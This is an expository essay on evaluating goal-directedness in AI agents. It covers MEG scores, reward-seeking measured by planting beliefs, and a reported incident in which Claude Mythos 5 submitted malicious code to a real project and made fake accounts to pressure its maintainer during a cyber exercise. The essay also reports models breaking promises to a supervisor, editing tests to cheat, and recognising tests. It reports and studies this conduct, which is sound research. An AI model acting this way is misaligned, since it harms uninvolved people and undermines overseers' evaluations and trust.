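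Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or right. If it moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best prediction scores $0.8\log 0.8+0.2\log 0.2=-0.50$. A 50/50 guess scores $\log\frac12=-0.69$, so the mouse's MEG for getting cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has the maximum MEG, 0.69.

Now suppose that a mouse has a systematic blunder. It always goes to the cheese, except when the cheese is behind a red door, and then it always goes the other way. The utility is 1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese, whatever the color of the door. The score depends on how often red doors come up:

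| Share of mazes with a red door | Mouse gets the cheese | MEG for getting cheese |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.69 |

The mouse is the same in every row. With 10 percent red doors, it scores exactly the same as a mouse that errs at random in a tenth of all mazes, so the measure does not distinguish a systematic blunder from random error. An adversary who had found the blunder would show the mouse only red doors. The mouse would then lose every time and get the maximum score, because a negative $\beta$, which stands for avoiding cheese, predicts its behavior perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that a policy that does as badly as possible scores as high as the best one, and they suggest a variant that makes the worst policy's score negative.

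The blunder shows up when we try a different utility function. "Get the cheese, but avoid it behind red doors" predicts the first mouse's behavior perfectly, even when 10 percent of the doors are red. The first mouse scores 0.69 on this goal, while the clumsy mouse scores only 0.22. But the first mouse might dislike red doors, want the cheese but wrongly believe that red doors are locked, or follow a stored rule to turn away from red. It would behave identically in all three cases and get the same scores, because MEG, like exploitability, depends on what an agent does and not on how it chooses.

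Explaining failures this way risks explaining too much, since anyone can relabel a repeated blunder as a goal. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions if the utility function is allowed to refer to them. They therefore advise against scoring a language model on the text it outputs. A low score does not prove that an agent has no goal, because the goal may concern something nobody measured.

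### Abilities that a model has but does not use

A model that keeps failing at a task may lack the ability, or may have it and not apply it. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to distinguish these cases. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities toward a given goal, and they infer a model's capabilities from its performance on subtasks.

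Suppose a model finds the necessary information in 90 percent of attempts when that is the whole task, and draws the right conclusion in 80 percent of attempts when it is given the information. If success at each step is independent and the model uses both abilities fully, it should complete the combined task 72 percent of the time. If it completes the task only 40 percent of the time, its measured abilities do not explain the shortfall.

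Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on tasks that require gathering information, thinking and carrying out a plan. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. The measure concerns only the goal in the instructions, so these models may still have had other aims. A model may also fall short because the combined task requires an ability that none of the subtasks tests, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

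Looking inside the network can narrow the causes further. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes probes for what an agent represents about its surroundings and its upcoming actions. The researchers then judge the agent's behavior against both that internal picture and the real surroundings. A mouse that turned away from a red door would look sensible if its internal map showed the door as locked.

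### When the grader wants something else

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated program, scores the model's output. A model that tries to do what its developers intend and one that tries to please the grader will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. We can tell which goal a model pursues only in situations where the two goals require different behavior, just as we can tell whether an agent is seeking the coin or the right-hand end of the level only when the coin is somewhere else.

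Stating in the prompt what the grader prefers doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognize a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what models believed. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of a model on opposite versions. In one version the grader prefers a certain style of code and the developers prefer the alternative. The other version swaps the preferences. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy uses the style, the pull of the grader $G$ over the developers $D$ is

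$$R(G\text{ for},\,D\text{ against})-R(G\text{ against},\,D\text{ for}).$$

The documents described what each party wanted but not how models behave, so a model could not just copy behavior from them. The researchers tested the method on three models, each trained to please one party: the grader, the users or the developers. The method mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

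They then tested four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. Their behavior in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

In a further test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using the tool. The documents set a grader that rewards finished tasks against leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. These are the rates at which each version broke its promise:

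| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished at all costs. Someone who saw only the 9 percent would think that this version had become more honest.

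A fixed habit of breaking promises would not have changed so much when the model's belief about what the grader rewards changed. As in outcome devaluation, the result shows that behavior depends on an expected outcome, but it doesn't show that the model compares possible futures. The model could have learned in training to do whatever it believes graders reward. The evidence also comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways too.

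### An attack that continued after the warnings

Højmark and colleagues found behavior that changed with a belief, while the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that telling a model who would get hurt hardly changed its behavior.

In a July 2026 cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and it had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

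In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the moment just before the model submitted the code. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from this summary and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access, and also asked it directly about the maintainer.

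After about four additions, the model wrote in most runs that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A simple habit is a poor explanation for the attacks, because the model worked out how to disguise its code and an explicit prohibition usually stopped it. But the summary already contained the strategy, so the model may have planned how to attack without reconsidering whether to. In the replays, the share of attacking runs that included any reasoning about real-world harm ranged from 11 to 57 percent across the models that attacked.

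Mythos 5 may instead have disbelieved the warnings. It often said that the maintainer was simulated. One reason it gave was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than Anthropic's less capable models did, so weak reasoning ability is an unlikely cause. The researchers suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task.

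Plain disbelief doesn't fit the main result, though, because the model's answers changed but its attacks did not. Its answers may not reflect what it assumes while it works. The researchers questioned it after each turn of a replay, and as the task went on, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated. Some suspicion was justified, because the replays were simulations.

The third possibility is that the model accepted that the maintainer was real but was indifferent to this. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 other simulated scenarios, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs. When it did not try, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning. Claude Opus 5 tried in 1 percent of runs and otherwise mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. Yet an entirely indifferent model would have little reason to keep arguing that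 its victim was not real.

Disbelief and indifference can also occur together. When Anthropic analyzed other incidents, it found both biased reasoning about whether the model was on the real internet and recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in narrow pursuit of a task.

Further experiments could distinguish these explanations. If the model kept attacking after learning that it already had the protected data, habit would become more plausible. If it stopped, the attack had probably served the task. An experimenter could then look for an internal representation of the maintainer as real or simulated and change it during the attack. If the model attacked because it didn't believe the maintainer was real, it should stop once it represents the maintainer as real. If it was indifferent, it should continue.

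### Whether an exploit should reassure anyone

Exploits arguably offer some reassurance. A system that fails badly in unusual positions is less broadly competent than its average results suggest, so it may also fail to carry out a long, harmful plan in unfamiliar conditions. People who know the weakness may be able to use it to stop the system. Some of Mythos 5's simulated attacks failed for ordinary reasons, such as being unable to get an email account.

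Bad behavior can also be narrower than it looks. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model could learn one way to cheat, such as skipping difficult tests, without any general drive to please graders. They examined two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained them on coding tasks. The grader's average influence on one feature of coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The same cheat apparently accompanied very different changes in the general tendency to please graders, though the documents concerned OpenAI's graders, which may matter less to a model from another company.

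But a weakness in one place leaves the agent's abilities elsewhere intact. KataGo was still planning when it lost to the cyclic attack, and the CoinRun agent still had its skills when it ran past the coin. Incompetence also becomes less reassuring as models improve. Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Mythos 5, tried to deliver malicious code in 8 percent of runs, and it too mostly cited practical obstacles when it held back. Järviniemi and colleagues think greater capability might partly explain the rise to 60 percent in Mythos 5.

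Repairing the failure doesn't reveal the aim either. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced goal misgeneralization by placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that agents trained with coins at varying points in the last fifth of a level could find them anywhere in the level. This rules out "run right" as the whole goal, but the agents might be looking for coins, round things or yellow things. The maze agent that preferred the gem shows that the difference between such goals can stay hidden until someone separates the features.

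The same problem is worse if the model is trying to please its grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that training such a model against a bad behavior may only teach it what graders reward in that setting. The model would then behave better but still have the same aim.

Newer Anthropic models attacked much less often than Mythos 5 in AISI's scenarios, and Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code. But the newer models also suspected far more often that they were being tested for alignment, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the models' aims had improved or the models had become better at recognizing tests. Højmark and colleagues suggest that changing models' beliefs through training could help in such cases, though a capable enough model might notice that the belief was planted.
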